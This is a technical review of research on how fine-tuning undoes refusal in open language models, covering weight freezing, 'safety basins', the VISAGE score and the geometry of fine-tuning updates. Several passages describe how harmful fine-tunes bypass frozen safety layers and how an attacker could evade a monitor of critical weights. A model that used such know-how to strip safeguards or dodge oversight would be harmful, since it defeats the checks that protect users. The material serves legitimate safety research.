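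Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways through the model that bypass the original safety mechanism. In the example with two weights, raising the second one creates such a pathway. The idea draws on research on GPT-2, an older language model. Training it to avoid toxic text taught it to bypass the parts that produce such text, but did not remove its ability to produce it. If the safety mechanism occupies few weights, many others could form a pathway around it. The freezing experiment fits this explanation but doesn't trace the new pathway, so it can't show whether the old mechanism still works.

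### Studies in which freezing worked

Li and colleagues had more success. They froze the band of middle layers they had identified as critical to safety and trained everything else, which largely preserved refusal. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the band runs from layer 6 to layer 14 and holds about 28% of the weights. They focused on fine-tuning with ordinary data or with backdoor data that had no malicious content.

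Later papers sum up the research on freezing safety-linked weights differently. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) says freezing is effective at maintaining baseline safety but makes the model somewhat less adaptable. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites findings that freezing these weights is not enough.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Under the superficial safety alignment hypothesis, alignment mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, which should need few units. Tests of this on Llama-2-7B-chat ranked neurons and attention channels by their importance for safety minus their importance for utility, then froze the top-ranked ones during training on Alpaca. The table compares this with freezing the middle layers. Llama Guard judged the answers to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions.

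| Frozen during training on Alpaca | ASR on AdvBench (refusal phrases) | Unsafe answers on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Nothing | 5.3% | 18.4% |
| 7.3%, chosen by unit | 3.0% | 12.1% |
| 28.1%, layers 6–14 | 3.9% | 12.1% |
| 28.1%, chosen by unit | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| About 72%, chosen by unit | 2.1% | 7.9% |

Freezing units reduced the damage in every case but never eliminated it. Even with about 72% of the units frozen, the share of unsafe answers was about three times that of the original model. The runs with frozen units trained for twice as many epochs, so less training does not explain their better results.

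These results are compatible with the near-total failure that Wei and colleagues report. Both experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, Alpaca, AdvBench and a search for refusal phrases in the answers. But with nothing frozen, the ASR was 5% in one and 94% in the other, so one fine-tune weakened refusal far more. A higher learning rate (larger steps during training) or more passes over the same few examples could explain the gap. Freezing also helped less where training did more damage. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Dolly, another public set of instructions, its ASR on AdvBench rose from 2% to 61%, and the most extensive freezing lowered it only to 41%.

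### Freezing against harmful data

None of these experiments used harmful training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested the published safety layers against 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They used full fine-tuning for three epochs, with a learning rate of 0.00002. As a control, they froze an equally wide band higher up in the model. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that each model refused, as a range over three runs:

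| Model | Safety layers | Original | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Control band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

The safety layers gave no more protection than the control band, except perhaps in Gemma-2B, where the ranges still overlap. The obvious difference from the original evaluation is the data, since that evaluation did not test the layers against direct training on harmful answers.

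Freezing can work well when there are fewer harmful examples. In a separate set of LoRA runs, Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on only five harmful examples. The model still refused 91–96% of harmful requests, compared with 0–5% when nothing was frozen. It refused only 16–24% when they froze the last 18 layers instead, so the choice of layers mattered. The protection held at ten examples but was mostly gone by 25.

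They found the same limit when they mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data. With 5 harmful examples in 100, the partly frozen model refused 74–92% of harmful requests and still learned its task. With 15, it refused 8–14%. Freezing could protect a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but an attacker can get around it by adding more.

### Where the damage went

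Lee and colleagues chose layers 0 to 17 based on an experiment. They ran the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alongside a version that no longer refused after harmful fine-tuning. At every token, they copied the original model's full internal state at one layer into the fine-tuned model. Copying at layer 12 restored almost no refusal, but copying at layer 15 brought refusal back to 77–91%. The layers above 15 could therefore still produce a refusal if they received the right input, even though fine-tuning had changed them too.

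This suggested protecting the layers up to that point, but when the researchers froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples, refusal still fell to 0–1%. Copying the original state at layer 15 now had no effect, because the lower layers were identical in both models. Refusal returned only when they copied the state at layer 27 or 28, so the second attack had broken a part of the model that the first had left usable.

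In five more models, freezing the layers found in the same way left refusal at 0–4%, and the point of recovery was again above the frozen layers. This is the best evidence for alternative pathways because it shows that refusal can fail without a change to the original site, and roughly where it fails instead.

The frozen models were somewhat less harmful than their refusal rates suggest, because freezing preserved some safe behavior other than outright refusal. It lowered the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe in all six models; in OLMo-2-13B, the share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Across the six, the share of answers that were safe despite containing no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. One model, asked for a program to steal company data, repeated the request and added that it was "highly illegal and unethical".

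### Is safety erased or bypassed?

If fine-tuning merely bypasses the safety mechanism, the original mechanism should still be there to recover. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that it is. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly and recorded each model's loss (how improbable a text is under the model) on many examples before and after fine-tuning. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of losses, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

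For harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, the correlation was at least 0.99 after LoRA and between 0.85 and 0.99 after full fine-tuning. For ordinary data, including code, medical questions and everyday instructions, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. Bach and colleagues also shifted the weights of Llama-3-8B in small steps along two directions and mapped how the loss changed. The map's curvature pattern differed between the original and fine-tuned models by 1.5% for harmful text and 20% for ordinary text. They conclude that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of weight space rather than erasing it.

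They used this idea to repair the models. Their method looks for a change in the weights that raises the loss on harmful text without spoiling the new task:

```
Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harmful
```

∇L_harmful is the direction in which the loss on harmful text rises fastest. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the task data curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H makes the step smaller in directions where the task loss curves more sharply. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the harmful loss rises equally fast in both, the step is 0.01 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The Hessian is too large to compute, so the researchers approximate it from a short series of trial steps on both task data and harmful text.

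The repair brought most of the refusals back. These are the shares of AdvBench requests that received a harmful answer:

| Model | Original | After LoRA on Dolly | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |

After full fine-tuning, the repair was less complete, lowering the share from 52% to 22.5% for Llama-2-7B and from 42% to 10.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

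The correlations are not a good measure of refusal. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.995, yet the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. A high loss on harmful text doesn't guarantee refusal either. When Bach and colleagues raised that loss by simply following the gradient, it rose higher than with their own method (25.9 against 15.5), but the model still gave harmful answers to 24.5% of requests.

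The successful repair is better evidence that the old mechanism survived, but it isn't proof. The experiment that trained 1% of Llama-3-8B's weights showed that refusal is also easy to add to a base model that never had it. The repaired Llama-3.1-8B was also more fragile than the original. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, it gave a harmful answer 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the original and 78% for the unrepaired model.

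The copying experiment by Lee and colleagues tests more directly whether the mechanism for refusing survives, because it adds no new training. It shows that much of the mechanism survives even a harmful fine-tune when the attacker can change every layer. Refusal in those models is therefore better described as "bypassed" than "erased", although which part survives depends on which layers the attacker can change.

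### What a monitor of the critical weights would miss

A monitor that compared only the critical weights before and after fine-tuning would have found no change in any of the models that Wei and colleagues trained with those weights frozen, including those with an ASR of 94%. An attacker who knew which weights were critical could freeze them on purpose. The experiments here do not include harmful training with only the sparse set frozen, but such training would probably break refusal, because 100 benign examples were enough to do so under that restriction.

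Any part of the monitor that checks MLP weights would miss some common fine-tunes, even when nobody is trying to evade it. Bach and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, and Lee and colleagues, in their main LoRA runs, only to the attention matrices. Refusal weakened or vanished although no MLP weight changed. Yet safety and utility overlap least in the MLPs, so they would be a natural place to look for weights that matter only for refusal.

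A monitor that watched whole layers would still miss some fine-tunes that undo refusal unless it covered nearly all the layers. When Lee and colleagues trained only the lowest four layers on 100 harmful examples, the refusal rate fell to between 0% and 32% in all six models. Training only the last layer lowered it to 13% or less in four of them. The two OLMo models refused more often, and OLMo-2-13B still refused at least 90% of harmful requests, but only when 39 of its 40 layers were frozen.

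## What is a safety basin, and how is it measured?

The second hypothesis concerns the whole model's position in weight space and doesn't require a list of critical weights, so freezing a few weights does not automatically defeat it. It requires a map of where in that space refusal holds and where it fails. Peng and colleagues drew such maps for several open models by changing the weights at random and testing each altered model on harmful requests.

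### Moving through weight space

The simplest map follows a straight line away from the aligned model:

```
f(α) = S(θ + α d)
```

Here θ is the aligned model's weights, d is a direction, and α sets how far to move the weights along it. The original model is at α = 0, and negative values of α move the weights in the opposite direction. S is a measure of safety, in this case the ASR. Peng and colleagues call f the safety landscape, where low values mean the model is safe.

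To choose a direction, they draw a random number for every weight from a normal distribution, then rescale the numbers in each layer:

```
dᵢ = (random numbers for layer i) / (their length) × ‖θᵢ‖
```

The norm ‖θᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. Suppose a layer has only two weights, 3 and 4, so its norm is 5. The random vector (1.6, −1.2) has length 2, and rescaling turns it into (4, −3), which has length 5. At α = 0.1, the layer's weights become 3.4 and 3.7, a change with length 0.5, a tenth of the norm. Without rescaling, the same random change could ruin a layer of small weights and barely affect a layer of large ones, and the landscapes of two models would not be comparable.

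Peng and colleagues varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps, because they found that changing a model by more than half its norm broke it completely. At each step, they had the model answer 80 AdvBench requests, always choosing the most probable next token, and measured the ASR by keyword matching. Each request accounts for 1.25 percentage points of the ASR.

A two-dimensional landscape uses two random directions:

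```
f(α, β) = S(θ + α d₁ + β d₂)
```

Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. For 7 billion weights, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.00001, and a right angle has a cosine of 0. The two-dimensional map requires about 400 altered models instead of 20, so Peng and colleagues mostly used the one-dimensional version.

They also map the line between two existing models, which they call interpolation. The direction is d = θ′ − θ, with no rescaling, so α = 0 gives the first model, α = 1 gives the second, and α = 0.5 gives the average of their weights. To compare two fine-tunes of one aligned model on a two-dimensional map, they take the direction from the aligned model to each fine-tune. They remove the component of the second direction that lies along the first, then rescale what remains to the first direction's length.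 For example, if the directions are (2, 0) and (1, 3), the second becomes (0, 3) and is then shortened to (0, 2).

### A flat floor and a steep wall

The first hint of a basin came from interpolating between the weights of Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed level near the chat model. This surprised Peng and colleagues, because a little fine-tuning easily breaks the model's refusal, so they might have expected small changes to the weights to raise the ASR sharply.

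They then tried random directions on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model built from the Llama-2 base model. In all four, the ASR stayed near its original low level for some distance and then rose almost in a single step. The models differed in how low this level was and how far it extended. The shape was similar when Llama Guard 2 judged the answers and when the requests came from a different benchmark, based on 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit.

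The steep wall could be an illusion if the models beyond it produce only nonsense, since keyword matching counts nonsense as a successful attack. Peng and colleagues therefore checked how fluently Llama-2-7B-chat wrote along one random direction. It remained fluent at distances where the ASR was already high, and broke down when |α| exceeded about 0.4. They also printed sample answers to a simple sum (8,000 dollars plus half as much again) and to a request for a tutorial on creating and distributing computer viruses:

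| α | The sum | The virus tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct | Begins a list of guidelines |
| 0 | Correct | Refuses |
| 0.25 | Fails to give a total | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

At −0.25 the model still worked but no longer refused, so there is a region outside the safety basin where the model stops refusing but keeps other abilities. However, the guidelines it wrote were vague and began with advice to identify "the needs of the person or organization you are trying to help". At 0.25 the model still refused but could no longer do arithmetic.

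### Two definitions of the basin

Peng and colleagues described the basin without defining its edge. Two later papers supply definitions, and they differ in a way that matters for detection. *AsFT* (2025) defines it on a two-dimensional map, as all the pairs (α, β) that satisfy

```
S(θ + α d₁ + β d₂) ≤ S_threshold,   |α| ≤ ε₁,   |β| ≤ ε₂
```

for random directions d₁ and d₂. The threshold and the limits ε₁ and ε₂ are choices, and a stricter threshold gives a smaller basin. A real fine-tune almost never lands on a plane through two random directions, so this definition cannot show whether it is in the basin.

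*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines the basin in the full weight space. It contains every model that can be reached from the aligned model by a path along which ASR stays at or below the threshold. This covers fine-tuned models, but it makes part of the second hypothesis true by definition, because any fine-tuned model whose ASR exceeds the threshold is outside the basin, however its weights changed.

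Finding out whether a model is inside the safety basin requires sending it harmful requests and scoring its answers. A weights-only test is meant to avoid this, so it would need a substitute for the basin's edge that can be calculated from the weight update, such as a maximum distance or a forbidden direction.

Even a perfect substitute would detect only unsafe outcomes, so it could miss harmful training. For example, the backdoored model that Qi and colleagues trained would probably count as inside the basin if the test requests left out its trigger words.

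### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues thought that the basin was specific to safety. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat along the same random direction on three subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The model's scores changed gradually, with no sharp edge. The pattern also differed by subject. Scores peaked at α = 0.2 in abstract algebra, and were slightly higher at 0.15 than at the origin in US foreign policy.

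In the main replication, *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) mapped Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Contrary to the earlier study, they found basins for mathematics, coding and general ability as well as for safety. They attribute the gradual decline in the earlier study to likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers and ignores what it would write. Those probabilities can shift gradually while the written answer stays the same.

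In this account, pretraining creates a large basin of basic ability, and fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for safety, mathematics and coding. The sample answers from Llama-2 fit this reasonably well, since the model stopped refusing before it lost fluency on one side, and lost arithmetic before it stopped refusing on the other.

If most abilities also decline steeply under random weight changes, a steep loss of refusal may reflect how language models respond to damage in general. It does not show that alignment has a special structure that harmful training has to break.

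Larger models tolerate more random change to their weights. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in Llama-2-13B-chat than in the 7B version. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen2.5 family, where the 0.5-billion-parameter model had no basin and the 32-billion-parameter model had the largest. Their paper, retitled *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* for publication in 2026, presents this growth with scale as a main finding. These results show that the basin also appears in newer models than the original four, but a limit on safe distance measured for one model size would not apply to another.

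### VISAGE

To reduce a landscape to one number, Peng and colleagues introduced VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". It is the average safety margin, meaning the gap between the ASR and its worst possible value of 100:

```
VISAGE = average of [ 100 − S(α) ]
         over α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, subject to S(α) < 100
```

Suppose a model has an ASR of 0 when |α| is at most 0.3 and an ASR of 80 beyond that. The safe stretch covers 60% of the range and has a margin of 100. The other 40% has a margin of 20, so VISAGE is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68.

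The condition at the end of the formula causes trouble. Read literally, it removes from the average every point at which all the attacks succeed. The next table applies the formula to four invented basins, each with an ASR of 0 inside:

| Edge of the basin | ASR outside | VISAGE, all points counted | VISAGE, points at 100 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 36 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 68 | 68 |
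| 0.1 | 100% | 20 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 60 | 100 |

If those points are dropped, a basin surrounded by total collapse scores 100 at any width, and a worse collapse raises the score. Peng and colleagues explain how to compute VISAGE in the instructions for their code, but they don't state whether the program drops these points.

Their results don't settle the question either. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.32. If the average included every point, and the ASR were 0 inside the basin and 100 outside, the edge would be at about 0.43. But in the sample answers above, the model had already begun to comply at −0.25. Unless the basin was unusually narrow in that direction, either safety collapses less completely outside it than Peng and colleagues describe, or their average leaves out some of the worst points.

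VISAGE also combines a basin's depth and width into one score. A model with an ASR of 32 everywhere would score 68, the same as the model in the worked example, even though it has no basin wall. Peng and colleagues describe their score as an average depth and suggest measuring width and smoothness separately in future work.

The score also varies with the random direction. For Llama-2, the average over three directions was close to the average over all eight sampled, so the later scores were averaged over three. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 90.40, Llama-2-7B-chat 85.32, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 82.04 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 77.37. Before any change to the weights, all four had an ASR of 2.5% or less on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, so VISAGE separates models that look almost equally safe on an ordinary test.

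The two-dimensional scores were lower, at 77.83, 73.26, 68.87 and 64.45. The corners of a square map are 0.71 of the norm from the aligned model, further than the ends of a line. Peng and colleagues state that the ranking was the same in both versions, so 73.26 is Llama-2's two-dimensional score. But their table of fine-tuning results lists 73.26 as Vicuna's score. This is probably a copying error for 77.37, and Vicuna ranks below Llama-2 with either figure.

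### The system prompt and the test requests

A model's basin can change greatly with the system prompt, even when its weights stay the same. Peng and colleagues recomputed VISAGE with different system prompts, including Llama-2's default prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, and a role-play prompt, which tells the model that it is an "Absolutely Obedient Agent".

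| Model | Own default prompt | Llama-2's prompt | Role-play prompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 85.32 | 86.56 | 80.68 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 90.40 | 78.40 | 81.10 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 52.65 | 20.78 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.54 | 64.90 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 77.13 | 56.13 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 81.61 | 73.56 |

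Removing the default prompt lowered the score of every model that had one. Mistral v0.1 fell from 74.11 to 20.78, a drop much larger than any gap between the four models in the original ranking. That ranking also depends on the prompt used. Llama-3 came first with the prompt borrowed from Llama-2, but without it would have scored 81.10, behind Llama-2 and Mistral v0.2 with their own default prompts.

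Peng and colleagues conclude that Llama-2's prompt enhances safety in all the models, which is true compared with using no prompt. Compared with the models' own default prompts, it helped Mistral v0.1 and Vicuna v1.5 but lowered the scores of Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3. The obedient role did less damage than the researchers expected, and two models scored slightly higher with it than with their defaults.

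Without a system prompt, Vicuna's original weights were at a local peak in the ASR rather than at the bottom of a basin, and small random changes made the model safer. Peng and colleagues suggest that its training rarely included conversations with an empty system prompt.

Adversarial requests can produce the same inversion. Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2 on six prompts known to work on it, taken from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks. Four succeeded against the original weights, an ASR of 67%, but some slightly altered versions of the model resisted far better. An attack tuned to one set of weights can fail when the weights shift. Six prompts are too few to measure the effect precisely. An attacker could also tune the prompts against several altered copies at once, which might make them work despite such shifts.

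A safety basin therefore depends on the system prompt, the set of requests and the method of scoring answers, as well as on the model. Fine-tuned weights that lie inside the basin measured with the developer's system prompt might lie outside the basin measured without that prompt, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out.

### Does a wider basin mean a safer fine-tune?

Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE as a way to measure, before any fine-tuning, how much a model's refusal is at risk. Their evidence is a comparison of Llama-2-7B-chat with Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They trained all the weights of both on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples for five epochs, then measured the ASR on 520 AdvBench requests:

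| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

(The VISAGE figure for Vicuna is the one from the model ranking.)

The model with the higher score was safer each time, but by four points at most, and both models had almost stopped refusing after fine-tuning on ten examples. With only two models, a score unrelated to risk would rank them correctly half the time. Vicuna also had the higher ASR before fine-tuning, so an ordinary safety test would have led to the same prediction.

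Newer models give the opposite result. Bach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 benign examples from Dolly. They chose the examples at random in one run, took those with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, in another, and took those with mid-sized gradients in a third.

| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE before fine-tuning | 78.5 | 67.7 |
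| ASR before fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| ASR after middling-gradient examples | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| ASR after random examples | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| ASR after large-gradient examples | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Qwen started with the higher VISAGE score and the lower ASR but ended up less safe in all three runs. This comparison again covers only two models, and their VISAGE scores may not be on the same scale, because Bach and colleagues adjusted the range of α for each model. A narrower range raises a fragile model's score by leaving out the distances at which it would fail. The result still removes most of the support for using VISAGE to rank different models by risk.

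VISAGE was more consistent across versions of the same model. After fine-tuning, Qwen scored 65.5 with middling-gradient examples, 57.0 with random ones and 48.8 with large-gradient ones, and its ASR rose in the same order. Llama's scores followed the same pattern. VISAGE also reflected damage that ASR alone understates. Random examples raised Qwen's ASR by about 11 points but lowered its VISAGE by 21.5. If ASR had risen by about 11 points throughout the basin, VISAGE would have fallen by about 11, so the basin probably also narrowed.

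Scores from different studies are harder to compare. When Bach and colleagues tested their curvature-aware repair method, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 21.1 after plain LoRA and 56.1 with the repair. In the other study, the model scored about 56 without any repair after training on random Dolly examples. Bach and colleagues used the original range of −0.5 to 0.5 for α, while the other study used a range calibrated to the model.

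## Why can a small fine-tune leave a basin that large random changes do not?

Llama-2-7B-chat can still refuse a harmful request after a random change to its weights with a quarter of their norm, yet Peng and colleagues got it to comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. This is puzzling only if fine-tuning moves the weights less than the random changes did, so it matters how far real fine-tuning moves them.

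### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Huanran Chen and colleagues published such lengths in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and on average the model still responded safely to at least 90% of AdvBench requests. Across 7 billion weights, noise of that size has a length of about 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or 251, which they treat as the basin's radius. They then measured the straight-line distance from this model to several others:

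| Distance from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to | Length |
|---|---|
| Version trained for 10 steps on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Version trained on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Version trained on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Its own base model | 26 |
| The developer's long-context version | 152 |
| Edge of the basin in a random direction | 251 |

The harmful update is about 3,500 times shorter than the basin's radius. The long-context update is about 2,100 times longer than the harmful one, yet Huanran Chen and colleagues found that the model stays safe along that direction within the basin's radius. A weights-only test that flagged long updates would therefore miss the harmful update and flag the long-context one. Direction also matters because moving the weights a distance of 26 to those of the base model undoes everything the model learned after pretraining.

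Some of these numbers are uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives noise levels of 0.01 and 0.03 for what seems to be the same safety test, which would make the radius three to ten times larger. It also gives no ASR for the harmful fine-tune at the point where training stopped.

Rounding may have shortened the harmful update too. Many people train models in bf16, a number format with so few digits that small changes to a weight are rounded away. In a first round of experiments for *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), this left 77–98% of the weights unchanged. The harmful update would have been short even without rounding. The widely used Adam optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so ten steps at the stated rate of 0.000001 could move the model by about 0.84 at most, which is 1/300 of the radius.

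*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured updates as a percentage of the length of the original weights, the scale Peng and colleagues used for random changes. The supervised fine-tuning stages of Olmo-3-7B, an openly documented model, moved its weights by 15–16%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, moved the weights of several models by only 0.01–0.1%. Fine-tuning updates can therefore differ in length by a factor of a thousand, and the longest are comparable in length to the random changes on the safety maps.

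Other measures of relative size give quite different results. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports an average relative change of 13–26% after full fine-tuning on school mathematics, but it averages the ratios for individual weights. If a weight of 0.1 and a weight of 0.0001 both change by 0.0001, the average of their ratios is about 50%, although the norm of the update is only 0.14% of the norm of the two weights.

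### How little of a random change goes in any one direction

A random change has no preferred direction, so on average each of n dimensions contains 1/n of its squared length, and a fixed subspace of d dimensions contains d/n. For example, a random arrow of length 1 in three-dimensional space has an expected squared height of 1/3.

Suppose that refusal in a model with 7 billion weights depends on 1,000 directions. A random change half as long as the weights then moves the model into that subspace by

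```
0.5 × √(1,000 / 7,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0002
```

of the weights' length. An update that lies entirely within the subspace gets just as far with a length of 0.0002, about 2,600 times less. This is only an illustration, because the number of directions that matter for refusal is unknown. With 100,000 directions instead of 1,000, the result would be about 0.002. Half the weights' length is also generous to random changes, since Llama-2 wrote gibberish at that distance.

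The same calculation explains why maps along different random directions look alike. With 1,000 sensitive directions, the share of a random direction's squared length that lies in the sensitive subspace typically varies by only 4% or 5% from one draw to the next. Nearly every random change therefore has a similarly small component in that subspace, and drawing more of them would not reveal the subspace.

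For the Qwen model, the explanation doesn't require guessing how many directions are sensitive. Noise of length 251 moves the model by only about 0.003 along any single direction chosen in advance. The harmful fine-tune moved it by 0.071 along its own direction, 24 times as far. The random tests therefore moved the model a long way overall but barely moved it in the fine-tune's direction.

Fine-tuning updates are far from random. Peng and colleagues note that a training path lies in very few dimensions and is almost at right angles to a random direction. They therefore plotted a harmful fine-tune of Llama-2 along the line from the original model to the final one. Each pass through the data moved the model further along this line, until the model was outside the basin.

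Shiromani compared real updates with random ones of equal length by how far each shifted the model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence. The ratio, called leverage, was about 5 for the Olmo-3 supervised stages and between 378 and 22,570 for DPO. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance for small changes, so a random change would have to be about 150 times as long (the square root of 22,570) to match the most effective DPO update. In long stretches of pretraining, leverage was about 1, so hundreds of thousands of steps together shifted the probabilities no more than a random change of the same length. These measurements used web pages, chats, mathematics and code, so they don't show how much leverage an update has over refusals.

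### Typical and worst-case directions

Huanran Chen and colleagues drew three kinds of landscape, with all directions scaled to the same length. The "most-case" landscape uses a random direction and has the flat floor and steep wall of a basin. For the "worst-case" landscape, they searched for the direction that damages the model fastest. Along the direction they found, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step in all three models.

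The third kind follows the direction of a real fine-tune, and they compared three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Fine-tune | Landscape along its direction |
|---|---|
| Developer's long-context version | Like a random direction, with a wide basin |
| Alpaca, one epoch | Narrower and steeper |
| AdvBench, 10 steps | Safety collapses quickly; mathematics, coding and general knowledge hold up |

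The harmful direction was therefore close to the worst case for safety but not for other abilities. The same pattern appeared with gradients from two sets of programming examples, one of secure code and one of code with hidden security flaws. The safety basin was much narrower in the insecure-code direction than in the secure-code direction, while general knowledge scores held up about equally well in both.

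The contrast between benign and harmful fine-tunes in these results is less clear than it looks. The paper uses "benign" for fine-tuning on data similar to the model's original training data, and calls the Alpaca run "normal". Alpaca has no harmful aim, but its direction was still worse than a random one. The landscapes may therefore reflect how unfamiliar the training data were as well as how harmful they were, and we can't separate the two with only one fine-tune of each kind.

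Scaling also stretches short updates. In the values published for random directions, neighbouring points are about 42 apart. If the fine-tuning landscapes use the same spacing, their first point beyond the original model is nearly 600 times as far from it as the harmful fine-tune went, and 13 times as far as the longer Alpaca run went. The landscapes show the effect of moving further in the same direction, which may differ from the effect of the fine-tuning itself.

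A theorem in the paper connects the random and worst-case landscapes. If a model gives safe answers with probability p under random noise of standard deviation σ, then after any update, harmful or not, the noisy version is safe with a probability of at least

```
Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − length of update / σ )
```

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee is 83% for an update of length 0.001, 61% for 0.003 and 2% for 0.01. For the harmful update of 0.071, it is practically zero. A basin with a radius of 251 therefore guarantees almost no safety against a well-aimed update of length 0.01. A much longer update may remain safe, as the long-context version shows, but only if its direction is favourable.

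### Curvature and the fourth-power law

Training on harmful answers moves the weights in a sensitive direction because it rewards the model for complying. Training on Alpaca gives no such reward, but Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a benign fine-tune can start in a harmless direction and then curve towards a sensitive one.

They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses, such as refusals. They assume that the aligned model already matches the ideal exactly, so that the slope of this measure is zero and only its curvature matters. For a small update, the loss of safety is then approximately

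```
½ Δθᵀ F Δθ
```

The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly a small step in each direction changes the model's output probabilities. Suppose a model has two weights and F is diagonal, with an entry of 100 for the sensitive weight and 0.01 for the other. Changing the sensitive weight by 0.1 shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while the same change to the other weight shifts it by about 0.00005.

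Springer and colleagues then define an Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts. In the formulas, g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss, H is that loss's curvature matrix, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the sensitive subspace.

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** F has d large values, each at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε. The directions of the d large values form the sensitive subspace.
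- **Initial orthogonality:** training starts out almost at right angles to that subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** the fine-tuning loss curves in a way that bends the path into the subspace, so ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ.

A small invented example shows how the bending works. Let x be an ordinary weight and y a sensitive one, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x + xy. At first, only a change in x lowers the loss, so training increases x and leaves y alone. Once x is positive, lowering y also reduces the loss, and training begins to push y down. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. If F has a value of 100 for y and 0 for x, safety develops as follows:

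| Training time t | x | y | Loss of safety, ½ × 100 × y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Doubling the training time makes the sideways movement four times as large and the loss of safety sixteen times as large.

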